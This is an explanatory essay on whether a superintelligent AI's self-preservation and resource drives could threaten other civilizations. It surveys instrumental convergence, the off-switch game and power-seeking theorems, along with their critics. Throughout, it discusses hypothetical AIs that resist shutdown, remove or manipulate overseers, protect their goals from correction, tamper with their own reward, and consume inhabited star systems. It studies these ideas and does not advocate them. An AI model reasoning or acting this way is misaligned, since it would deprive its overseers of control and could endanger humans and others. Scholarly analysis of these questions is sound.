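# Could a Superintelligent AI's Drive for Self-Preservation Threaten Other Civilizations?

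## The question, the terms and the argument in outline

Research on AI risk mostly concerns what a very capable artificial intelligence might do to the people who built it. A smaller body of work concerns what it might do to civilizations on other planets, if any exist. The main argument is that an AI far more capable than any human would keep itself running and gather resources whatever its ultimate aim, and that it would then spread to other stars and destroy or displace whoever lived there. No such AI exists, and nobody has found evidence of a civilization beyond Earth, so the discussion relies mainly on philosophy, game theory and cosmology, and to a lesser extent on experiments with present AI systems.

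Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, stated the claim plainly in a 2023 parable. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky reprinted it in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the parable, two engineers discuss whether their AI would pursue a single thing to the exclusion of everything else, while one of them turns up its computing power. The AI becomes superintelligent as they talk. It burns humanity and the rest of the biosphere for fuel, pulls the hydrogen out of the sun to fuse it more efficiently, and uses the energy to launch itself outward at close to the speed of light. It then rips apart other stars, including some that young alien civilizations orbit, and burns the aliens and their children too. With all this material, it builds galaxies of puppet shows with no audience, in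 which vaguely human figures dance in ways that satisfy some drives it picked up in training.

The aliens in Soares's parable have done nothing to provoke the AI and pose no danger to it. They happen to live next to a supply of hydrogen. Self-preservation plays very little part in the story, since the AI had itself disassembled long ago because keeping the original machine was not the most efficient way to get more shows. Soares wrote the parable to answer people who think that an AI with sufficiently complex goals would be a worthy heir to humanity, and it illustrates the danger to aliens without arguing for it. In their own commentary, Yudkowsky and Soares add the general claim behind the story, which is that most possible minds place no value on the existence of minds unlike themselves. They argue that such a mind with absolute power would be free to "kill its neighbors (or prevent any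 neighbors from ever coming into existence)".

### A danger that runs in both directions

Turchin (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, proposed the term "a-risk" for an event in which humans cause the extinction of aliens or prevent their future appearance. He sees two main ways for humans to affect all other civilizations. One is a physics experiment that accidentally makes empty space collapse into a lower-energy state, a change that would spread outward and destroy everything in its path. The other, which is relevant here, is a wave of AI from Earth, "whether friendly or not", so even an AI devoted to human welfare could cause an a-risk. Human settlers could also prevent aliens from appearing, without killing anyone, by occupying or using up planets where life might later have arisen. Turchin ranks a catastrophe of this type as morally worse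 than human extinction because far more sentient beings would die, which assumes that the lives of distant strangers count.

*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that readers were debating in November 2025, describes the race to build superintelligence as a bet that stakes "the future of every living world within our region of the cosmos". The post limits this claim to the case where life is common and superintelligence is rare. If life is rare, there are few worlds to lose, and if superintelligence is common, the living worlds around us would face other AIs even if Earth never built one.

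Writers on extraterrestrial intelligence have more often worried about the reverse case, an alien AI that threatens us. Naudé (2023) approaches this case as an economist in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, starting from the Copernican principle, the working assumption that Earth is not special. If the development of AI on Earth would end in an AI that spreads through the galaxy, the same should happen elsewhere, and some civilizations may have a head start of hundreds of millions of years. Making human-built AI safe would not protect us from an alien AI, because we have no obvious way to shape its goals. Naudé expects such an AI to be hostile, partly because each side has reason to strike first and partly because civilizations compete for territory.

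His case has the same structure as Turchin's, with humanity in the place of the aliens. General reasons to expect an AI from Earth to destroy its neighbours, or to show restraint, therefore also apply to AIs from elsewhere, but reasons that depend on how engineers on Earth train their systems do not.

### Terms

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every cognitive task, including planning and developing technology. Most of the vocabulary for its motives comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants because they help achieve a final goal. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It would also want computers, but only to calculate more decimals. An AI "wants" a result,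 in this sense, if it picks its actions because they lead to that result, whether or not it has feelings.

Agents with very different final goals may still share some instrumental ones. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain things, including survival and resources, would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Stephen Omohundro, whose earlier papers Bostrom builds on, spoke of "basic drives". Bostrom finds the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests an urge. He remarks that people have no drive to fill out a tax return, but do it because failing to would get in the way of other things they want. An AI's "drive for self-preservation" is likewise better understood as pursuing survival for the sake of its other goals.

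Self-preservation means acting to keep oneself, or successors with the same goals, in operation. The definition includes successors because software can copy itself or move to another machine. Bostrom concludes that the survival of its goals would matter to such an agent, but that its survival as a particular physical object need not matter much. By this definition, the AI in Soares's parable preserved itself, because its probes carry on the work even though the original machine is gone.

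An AI is misaligned if its goals differ in important ways from those its makers intended. Whether an AI is misaligned does not determine whether it threatens other civilizations. An aligned AI could threaten them if its makers want every star they can get, and a misaligned AI could turn against its makers without ever leaving their planet.

The last term, existential risk, needs a broader definition here. Bostrom introduced the phrase in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he defined it as a risk whose realization "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in Naudé). In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) again refers to threats to the entire future of humanity. Both wordings refer to life from Earth, but the same idea applies to any civilization, for which an existential risk is a risk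 of extinction or of permanently losing most of its future.

### Three harms

An expanding AI could kill an existing civilization, confine it permanently without killing it, or prevent a civilization from ever arising.

*Existential Risks* gives a reason to take confinement seriously, though it may look like the mild option. Bostrom classes the gravest outcomes as "terminal", a category that includes death and a lifetime prison sentence for one person, and genocide and permanent enslavement for a whole people. A civilization confined to one planet forever, with an AI in possession of everything around it, would be in a comparable position. This could happen without any guards, since Bostrom notes that an agent that starts late may find nothing left to colonize if others have already secured the accessible resources of the cosmos. The loss depends on how much of the civilization's future lay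 elsewhere. It would be nearly total for a civilization that would have filled a galaxy, but might be very small for one that would never have left home.

Prevention differs from the other harms on the list because it has no existing victims. If a planet's microbes would have led to a civilization in a billion years, there is no civilization yet whose future could be at risk. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether it is bad that people who might have existed never do, and a reader who thinks it is not bad can leave prevention off the list.

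Both existing definitions cover killing, but each leaves out one of the other two harms. Existential risk, as extended above, leaves out prevention, and Turchin's a-risk leaves out confinement.

### The argument in six premises

Writers on the subject rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from their work, it has six premises.

1. A capable agent has reason to preserve itself. Most goals lie at least partly in the future, and an agent that is still running then can do more for them than one that somebody has switched off.

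2. Its goals call for resources far beyond its home. Matter and energy are useful for almost any project, and the premise is that an AI would go on finding uses for more of them after it had taken what its own planet and star could supply.

3. Real AI systems will be such agents. Premises 1 and 2 describe an idealized planner with a definite goal. This one connects the planner to the machines that engineers actually build.

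4. It could reach other stars and galaxies. The usual proposal is the self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the material it finds, so that a single successful launch can start an expansion without limit of numbers.

5. Civilizations exist there. They have to be within the region the probes can reach, and they have to be there when the probes arrive.

6. It would destroy or displace them. Displacement covers whatever falls short of killing, including confinement.

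The conclusion needs all six premises, so modest doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. As an illustration, if each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be about 26 per cent. The harm of prevention needs only a weaker version of premise 5, that there are places where a civilization would otherwise have arisen.

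Bostrom is usually cited for the early part of the argument, but premises 5 and 6 go beyond his analysis. In *The Superintelligent Will* he describes a sphere of infrastructure growing outward from the home planet at some fraction of the speed of light, until the expansion of the universe puts the remaining galaxies out of reach. He assumes that the region is "uninhabited by intelligent life". Where an AI is unsure whether other powerful AIs exist, he writes, strategic considerations complicate its reasons in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

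### Two routes to harm

Premise 6 does not specify why the AI would do harm. Bostrom gives two different reasons in his conclusion. The AI that calculates pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if possible, to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goals. In a footnote, he applies this to humanity, noting that human beings might be threats and certainly are physical resources. The same could be said of an alien civilization.

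On the first route, the AI attacks another civilization because that civilization might one day destroy it, disable it or block its plans. Only this route is self-preservation in the strict sense. On the second, the AI uses up something the civilization depends on, such as its star, and the inhabitants die or lose their future as a side effect. This happens in Soares's parable, where the AI would have acted the same way if the planets had been empty.

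The two routes can be hard to tell apart, because an AI can also use resources to protect itself. Bostrom points out that an AI could use extra matter for backup systems and perimeter defences, so it might take apart an inhabited star system to fortify itself against some third party. A case belongs to the first route if the AI harms a civilization because of what that civilization might do, and to the second if the AI is after the material in the civilization's star or planet, whatever the material is for.

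Either route can lead to any of the three harms. Confinement can result from the loss of all the surrounding stars, but it can also be a security measure. Turchin imagines an alien AI already hidden in our solar system that leaves humanity alone, except that it has to stop us from building a self-improving AI in order to protect itself. Prevention can also happen in both ways. Turchin cites a 2018 article by Berezin on why the first civilization to spread would also be the last. That civilization would shut out all others through colonization and "military self-protection measures".

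Removing rivals depends mainly on premise 1, and an AI might do it even if it did not seek more resources. Consuming stars depends on premise 2 and requires no concern about rivals. A civilization that could prove itself harmless would be safe from an AI that attacks only threats, but not from one that wanted its star.

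## Why an agent with goals would have reason to preserve itself

As Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), even a chess-playing robot would resist people who tried to turn it off, unless its designers took great care. The robot's only goal is to win games of chess, and nobody has programmed it to fear destruction or value its own existence.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of his paper presentation, defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. A robot built to win at chess therefore compares actions by how many wins it expects from each. It can't win games while unplugged, so it picks a plan that prevents anyone from unplugging it. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that if the robot expects an engineer to keep trying to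 unplug it, it has reason to stop him permanently. It needs no hostility towards him to have this reason, and nothing in its goal of winning at chess counts against murder.

Omohundro's robot weighs all its options on a single scale of value, which real machines may not do. He argued that advanced systems would come to do so because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles forever without ending up better off. A system able to rewrite its own code would have reason to remove such inconsistencies before anyone exploited them. Bostrom doubts that this reason is always strong, since an agent that does not expect to meet a clever exploiter may lose little by staying inconsistent. The case for self-preservation depends mainly on the agent looking ahead and preferring futures in which its goal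 is better achieved, so its preferences need not be perfectly consistent.

Bostrom argues more cautiously that an agent with a goal for the future could, in many scenarios, do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. People often also value survival for its own sake. Designers could build an AI that doesn't, but Bostrom claims it would still care about surviving "to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions.

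Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue survival because it is useful for many goals. This inference needs some care, because something useful can still have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits, or conflict with something else the agent values. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of an AI that also values respect for human preferences.

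### How much survival is worth

Suppose an agent can make one unit of something a year for 100 years and wants to make as many as possible. Each year, it has a 1 per cent chance of being permanently shut down before it makes that year's unit. Its chance of making a unit in year *t* is therefore 0.99 to the power *t*, and its expected total over the century is the sum of these chances, about 63 units. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent would raise that total to about 95. The agent would therefore give up as many as 32 units to lower the risk, even though survival is not part of its goal. It would not give up 40, though a creature terrified of death might give up any number.

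The value of reducing the risk depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. The same reduction would be worth about half a unit to an agent with only 10 years of work left, and about 533 units to one with 1,000 years left. An agent that faces a constant risk of 1 per cent a year can never expect more than 99 units, however long it plans to work. If its plans cover the time it takes to cross a galaxy, it could expect to achieve only a tiny fraction of what it hopes to, even if the yearly risk were very small.

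Discounting, which means giving less weight to later results, weakens an agent's reason to preserve itself. If the agent gives each year's unit a tenth less weight than the previous year's, the reduction in risk is worth less than one unit, even over the full century. The informal argument shows that many agents have some reason to survive, but the strength of that reason depends on the agent's time horizon and on how much it must give up to protect itself.

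### What the agent preserves

This calculation doesn't depend on which machine makes the units. Suppose the agent sets up a copy elsewhere, each machine has an independent 1 per cent risk of failing each year, and if one fails, the survivor replaces it by the end of the year. Both would fail in the same year once in 10,000 years on average. If the two together still make one unit a year, their expected total is about 99.5 units.

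The improvement depends on the two risks being independent. Copies in different places protect well against fires and power failures, but less well against people who have decided to stop the AI and would look for every copy. Omohundro expects systems to spread their copies out and to create "proxy agents", separate systems that work for the same goals. Survival alone could therefore give an AI a reason to leave its planet, because a system with working copies around several stars would not lose everything in a disaster at one of them.

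An agent that values a result could also let itself be replaced. If engineers offered a new machine with the same goal that made two units a year, the old one would have reason to hand over its work and let them scrap it. It could also take itself apart for materials, like the AI in Soares's parable. But the agent would have to trust its successor. Omohundro argues that copies would usually still protect themselves, because each is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. If an agent saw a 10 per cent chance that its successor would abandon the goal at once, it would expect to lose a tenth of the successor's output, and would weigh that loss against the benefits of handing over.

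Evolution has given animals a survival instinct, in which pain, hunger and fear protect them without any calculation of what their survival is for. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) describes persistence as the implicit goal of everything that evolves, and locates that goal in the type of organism more than in the individual animal. Menezes argues that people wrongly assume all intelligent beings want to keep existing, when they should expect this only of those that evolved. On his view, a designed system starts without that desire. A large population of self-copying machines could still evolve self-protection, because if the copies differed slightly, those that happened to protect themselves and multiply best would become more common.

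An AI could also have survival as a final goal, either because its designers gave it that goal or because it acquired it in training. It might then refuse to let a better successor replace it, and it would keep defending itself after finishing all its tasks. An agent that values survival only as a means would have no reason to do either. A promise to continue its work after shutdown might therefore satisfy an agent that cares about the work, but not one that values survival for its own sake.

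### Self-preservation and goal preservation

A machine can keep running after someone changes its goal, and judged by the old goal, this can be worse than destruction. Omohundro imagines an arsonist persuading a book-loving agent to burn books. If the agent could foresee this change and could prevent it only by shutting itself down, its present values would favor doing so. In a milder case, the chess robot resists an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

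Bostrom considers preserving the final goal to be, in a sense, more fundamental than survival. An agent is more likely to promote its present goals in the future if it still has them, so it has reason to prevent changes to them. He and Omohundro both allow exceptions. An agent might make keeping its word a final goal, and let others inspect the change, so that they would trust it enough to make a deal. It might add a desire to take revenge even when doing so harms itself, in order to deter attackers, an idea Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. A defeated military system might accept a partial change to its goals if the alternative was complete destruction. An agent therefore has some room to bargain with a strong opponent, since giving up part of its goal can be the best way to save the rest.

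Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the claim that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals because doing so helps achieve them. Suppose an AI's goal on Monday is to make paperclips, and that evening it changes its goal to making stamps. On Tuesday it makes no paperclips, but by then it no longer has a goal that paperclips would serve. On their account, instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has, and they argue that merely giving up a goal does not break this requirement. Their objection is about what rationality requires, so it does not imply that AIs will in fact drop their goals.

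In the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one commenter replied that AIs will probably judge the future by their present values. The commenter described such an agent as maximizing the expected sum of V_t0(s_t), where s_t is the state of the world at a later time t, and V_t0 is the value the agent assigns to that state by its standards at the present time, t0. An AI that values paperclips now would therefore count a future without them as bad, even if it would no longer value them by then. The commenter added that people are roughly like this, that current AIs seem to be a bit like this, and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that are not.

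This reply moves the question from what rationality requires to what kind of agent people are likely to build. It seems enough to defend the claim that long-term planners would preserve their goals. Those are the agents that matter here, because an AI that did not now care what happened in a million years would have little reason to start a project that long. The objection may also prove too much. Similar reasoning would suggest that an agent has no reason to avoid destruction, since it would have no goals left to fail afterwards. Yet an agent with a goal for next year plainly has some reason to avoid being destroyed today. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds a bias towards preserving desires even in agents whose desires are chosen at random, although he is otherwise critical of the convergence thesis.

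### When the reason fails

An agent whose only task ends this afternoon gains nothing by running tomorrow. But Bostrom points out that even the goal of making 32 paperclips might never end, because the agent could keep checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. It would do so only if checking had no relevant downside and it had nothing better to do. It would eventually stop if each check had a small downside, or if its goal counted 99.9 per cent certainty as success. An agent may also have no reason to keep running once it has started an unstoppable process towards its goal.

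An agent's goals can also include being shut down. Thorstad describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley implying that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome of shutdown will reliably try to bring it about. Such an agent would have no motive to preserve itself, but it might provoke people into pressing the shutdown button. Giving the agent a goal of complying with shutdown requests would avoid this, if engineers could do so reliably.

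An agent that is unsure of its goal can have reason to welcome correction. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues studied this in what they called the off-switch game. An AI has a plan meant to benefit a person but is unsure how the person would value it. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait, letting the person switch it off. Suppose the AI sees a 60 per cent chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it does 10 worth of harm. Going ahead has an expected value of 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows whether the plan is harmful and stops it only if it is, waiting has an expected value of 6. The AI therefore does best by leaving the off switch alone, because the person knows something about the plan that it doesn't.

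This depends on how well the person judges. With the numbers above, waiting beats going ahead as long as the person is right more than 60 per cent of the time. If the AI were 95 per cent sure that the plan was good, the person would have to be right more than 95 per cent of the time. A superintelligence that had studied its makers for years might be so sure of what they wanted that it would lose this reason to accept shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) adds that an agent entirely sure of its goal might still value oversight if it expected people to catch mistakes in how it pursued that goal. Neither reason gives an AI much cause to defer to an alien civilization, which would have no special knowledge of what the makers intended and little interest in helping the AI achieve it.

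Menezes has a more radical doubt, that a designed superintelligence would stop doing anything at all. He illustrates this with a program that has to put eight numbered tiles in order in a sliding-block puzzle. The program scores 100 minus the number of moves for a solved puzzle, and the best solution takes two moves, for a score of 98. Once Menezes lets the program alter its own scoring rule, it can set its score to infinity without touching the tiles, and after finding this option it makes no further progress on the puzzle. He argues that no safeguard would hold, because a superintelligence could by definition find ways around any barrier a human designer thought of. On this view, self-preservation is a danger mainly in AIs that evolve. He adds that a designed AI might start an evolutionary process before it learned to rewrite its own score, and that strongly protecting the scoring rule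 would make this more likely by giving the AI more time.

Menezes's argument is weak because it judges the alteration by the new rule, which makes it worth infinity. Under the original rule, the alteration wastes a move and leaves the puzzle unsolved, scoring minus 1 when 98 was available. A program that judges its options by its current rule would therefore leave the rule alone, even if it could change it. Omohundro makes the same distinction with his chess robot. A robot whose goal is to maximize an internal counter of wins may simply increase the counter, but a false count does nothing for a robot whose goal is to win actual games. Menezes's objection thus applies to systems whose goal is a high score, and it is uncertain which kind engineers will build. Even a score-maximizing system might not be harmless. If its goal were to maximize total reward over time, it would have reason to protect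 the machine that held the counter.

### Goals that shutdown would set back by definition

Omohundro and Bostrom argue from what would be useful for most goals. Clark defends a narrower claim that does not depend on how common different goals are. If an agent must keep running for some time to achieve its goal, shutting it down sooner means it achieves less of that goal. Clark says this holds "by entailment", because it follows from the description of the goal. He writes the expected result as X\* minus d, where X\* is what the agent would achieve if nobody ever intervened and d is the expected loss from intervention. This loss grows as people become more likely to use their power to stop the agent. In the example of the yearly units, X\* is 100, and d is about 37 if the risk of intervention is 1 per cent a year and about 5 if it is 0.1 per cent.

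Clark limits the claim to goals and agents that meet three conditions. The goal must require the agent to keep operating, which excludes goals that the agent can hand to others or achieve by starting an irreversible process. The agent must also treat its goal as settled, meaning that it sees no benefit in human intervention, either as information about the goal or as a check on its own errors. Finally, the goal must not depend on the existence or welfare of the people who hold the off switch. Winning at chess meets this last condition, and so does minimizing human suffering, since there would be no human suffering if there were no humans.

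Clark concedes that the claim, with so many conditions attached, is close to true by definition. It also leaves open how strong an agent's reason to preserve itself would be. People supply the electricity and hardware that an AI on Earth runs on, so an AI that removed them could lose more than it gained. Clark therefore considers that an agent might respond to the risk of intervention by complying, making itself indispensable, influencing its overseers or removing them, depending on the drawbacks of each option.

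An AI whose goal requires people to exist and flourish could not achieve it if it eliminated humanity. But it might still manage the people in charge so that they never use the off switch. Such a goal also protects only those whose welfare it includes. An AI devoted to human flourishing could destroy an alien civilization that threatened to shut it down and still achieve its goal, unless that goal also gave weight to alien lives.

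## What the theorems about power-seeking prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that survival helps with many goals, but they did not count the goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to count them in a mathematical model in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They proved that, in many environments where shutdown is permanent, an agent does better by staying on for most of the goals it could have. Most other theorems about power-seeking build on their model. The main exception is an earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares about how an agent allocates resources.

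### The model

The model has one agent and a finite number of *states*, each of which describes the whole situation at one moment. In each state the agent picks an *action*, which determines the next state, or how likely each possible next state is. Every state has a *reward*, a number that the agent collects for each step it spends there. A reward function lists the rewards of all the states and represents the agent's goal.

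Later rewards may count for less. A reward is multiplied by the discount rate, γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts as 8.1. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient. Computer scientists call this kind of set-up a Markov decision process. Turner and colleagues assume that the agent is optimal, meaning that it always follows a plan with the highest possible total of discounted rewards.

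Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they imagine drawing the agent's reward function at random. They work out the best total the agent could collect from that state under each possible draw, and take the average:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V(s, γ, R) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ, R) is the highest discounted total reward that an agent with goal R could collect from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that. The factor in front converts a total into a reward per step. An agent that collected a reward of r at every later step would have a discounted total of γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor gives r.

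Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever and collects that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. If the agent could stay where it is or move permanently to one other state, it would receive the larger of two random numbers, and its power would be 2/3. With a choice among 99 states, its power would be 99/100. Power in this sense need not be power over anyone, since the model contains only one agent.

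### Counting goals

Suppose an agent must end up permanently in one of four states, one of which is shutdown, and its reward depends only on which state that is. If we assign four different rewards to the states at random, shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of cases, so three-quarters of the possible goals favour avoiding it. With 100 end states, shutdown is best in only one case in 100. This is because the agent has more alternatives, any of which could have the highest reward, not because it has a stronger aversion to shutdown.

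*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified version of Pac-Man, the video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In this version, Pac-Man can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and death gets the 10 in two of them. In the other four, Pac-Man does best by dodging the ghost.

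There are infinitely many reward functions, so nobody can list them all. Turner and colleagues instead start from any one reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way. Each shuffled version is called a *relabelling* because it is equivalent to leaving the rewards in place and swapping the names of the states. When they write that "most" reward functions favour action A over action B, they mean that, for every starting reward function, at least as many relabellings favour A as favour B. A tie satisfies this definition, so "most" does not necessarily mean a large majority. Their stricter results also show that, for at least some starting reward functions, more relabellings favour A than favour B.

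One of the two main results is that actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal. The precise version compares the lists of futures that two actions, A and B, allow, where a future is a record of how often the agent would visit each state, with later visits discounted. It assumes that swapping the names of some pairs of states would turn the list for B into part of the list for A, that the agent cannot return to its starting state after B, and that no other action leads to the places that A and B lead to. Under these assumptions, at every discount rate, at least as many relabellings favour A as favour B. The same holds for the amount of power each action leads to.

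The proof matches every reward function that favours B with its own partner that favours A, made by swapping the rewards of the paired states.

Few environments are symmetrical enough to meet these conditions. The other main result applies more widely, but only to agents so patient that they maximize their average reward per step over an endless future. Such an agent cares only about where it settles, not what it collects on the way, and it tends to settle in the part of the environment that offers more places to settle. The precise result concerns long-run patterns, where a pattern is the share of time the agent ends up spending in each state. Suppose one set of patterns contains a relabelled copy of another, and neither set shares states with the remaining patterns that could be best. Then at least as many relabellings put the best pattern in the larger set as in the smaller one.

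Shutdown allows only one pattern, in which the agent spends all its time in a single state. If the agent could stay for ever in any other state, at least as many relabellings favour settling somewhere else as favour shutdown. If there are two or more such states besides shutdown, the relabellings that favour settling elsewhere can outnumber those that favour shutdown. An agent cannot leave shutdown, so if it would do best to settle elsewhere, it has to avoid shutdown from the start.

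It is not true by definition that optimal agents seek power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where, for most goals, seeking power is a detour. From one position the agent can still settle in any of three places, and from another in only two of the three. With random rewards, these positions have powers of 3/4 and 2/3. Yet moving to the more powerful position is optimal for only a third of goals, because an agent that wants one of the two places reachable from both positions gets there sooner by going directly.

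### Where the proof ends

These theorems concern a single agent that sees the whole state of its environment and plans perfectly. Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks hide part of the state and that trained systems are rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to generalize. They also conjecture, without proof, that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking agents would tend to disempower others.

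In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He also thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that misaligned AI will wipe out humanity within 50 years if AI research stays on its present course. That figure is his personal judgement and does not follow from the theorems.

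Turner and Tadepalli extended the counting argument to agents that are not optimal. They call a way of making decisions *retargetable* if, for every setting of its rewards that leads to shutdown, some rearrangement of those rewards avoids it. If each such setting has *n* rearrangements that avoid shutdown, none shared with another setting, then the settings that avoid shutdown outnumber those that lead to it by at least *n* to 1. Even an agent that picks an outcome at random meets this definition, but an agent that does the same thing whatever its rewards does not.

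A system can also fail the test because it is incompetent. An algorithm that never learns to leave the first room of a video game will stay there whatever rewards its designers place outside. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will be more retargetable, which would explain why today's weaker systems show less of the tendency. Their result covers many more kinds of agent, but it still relies on counting rearrangements of rewards, so any objection to that method also applies to it.

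### From avoiding shutdown to harming others

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines how far such results support the case that AI could cause a catastrophe. He separates three claims that other writers often treat as one. *Goal realization* is the claim that some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal pursuit* is the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic goal pursuit* is the claim that they are likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

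Each step needs its own argument. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Most people pursue some money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An AI could likewise want some power without being willing to do anything to get it. The argument about other civilizations needs a claim as strong as the catastrophic one, because an AI that took a few lifeless star systems and then stopped would not destroy anyone.

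Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of *premise shifting*, because they prove something about shutdown when the argument needs something about disempowerment. A tendency to avoid shutdown would make an AI that is already trying to disempower humanity harder to stop, but it does not show that an AI would try. Thorstad allows that it might show this if the AI could stay on only by disempowering everyone. But an AI could also hide, copy itself or keep its operators happy, and nothing in the model shows that it would be more likely to choose conquest. Turner and colleagues' definition of power does not show this either. They define an agent as more powerful when it is better placed to achieve goals, and Thorstad points out that its goal might be to benefit humanity or save the whales.

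Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also supports the claim that AIs would tend to keep their options open, but not the conclusion that they would disempower people. By Thorstad's account, Gallow argues that disempowering humanity might close off options, for instance by leaving an AI with fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also distinguishes keeping an option open from making it as secure as possible. A traveller can keep a route open by not burning a map, without hiring guards to protect the map. Few instrumental goals are convergent on Gallow's assumptions. He concludes that showing that AIs will seek power in a troubling sense requires further assumptions about what they want.

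### Dreamland

In his next objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything outside, so the theorem about options implies that most reward functions favour entering it. For example, with three end states outside and 97 inside, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 97 cases out of 100.

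If agents would enter Dreamland, engineers could make them safe by building one. A sophisticated agent might instead see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and treat the whole network as it would treat shutdown. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but it implies that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. The large number of alternatives to shutdown would then also be weak evidence that an agent will avoid shutdown.

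Turner and Tadepalli discuss a similar case in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player has five possible actions. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If its goal assigns rewards to actions, climbing down is best in one case in five, so most goals lead to death. If its goal assigns rewards to outcomes, staying alive is best for most goals, because a living player can reach far more outcomes. The share of goals that lead to survival therefore depends on whether the goals are about actions or outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents that choose by outcomes more worrying, but also more useful.

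At least for survival, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives an argument that does not depend on the number of states. Tarsney considers an agent facing a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each plan gives the agent some probability of each outcome, and he compares positions by the plans they make available. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose it. If the position would let the agent do at least slightly better whatever it wanted, the agent is almost certain to choose it. The random goals do not favour any outcome in advance, and he leaves out agents that do not care what happens. He makes no assumptions about discounting or about rewards that accumulate.

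A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything. A surviving agent could choose to do nothing, so survival offers at least as much as destruction. Adding more sheep to Dreamland does not change this, because an agent outside that could still enter tomorrow has all the options inside, a day late, as well as those outside. Tarsney admits that this is slightly idealized. An agent that has resisted shutdown can no longer have complied, so if it wanted to have complied, survival has left it worse off.

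### Whether real goals resemble random ones

Thorstad's last objection is that relabellings are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on its own values, so a shuffled version of them matters only if the agent could easily have had it. He imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would give a man who finds robbery mildly good and helping terrible. Thorstad does not think he came close to becoming this man. If he adds blackmail and murder to the list, a crime comes out best in three-quarters of the relabellings, but this does not make him any more likely to have become a criminal. Likewise, an AI with some capacity for moral learning and reasonably good training data might have been very unlikely to end up with most of the goals that the relabellings count. Tarsney's results do not rule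 this out either, and he acknowledges that he has not argued that the goals of real AIs will be anything like random.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, had already tried to account for training. They count only the goals that fit an agent's training, meaning the reward functions under which its behaviour in training was optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

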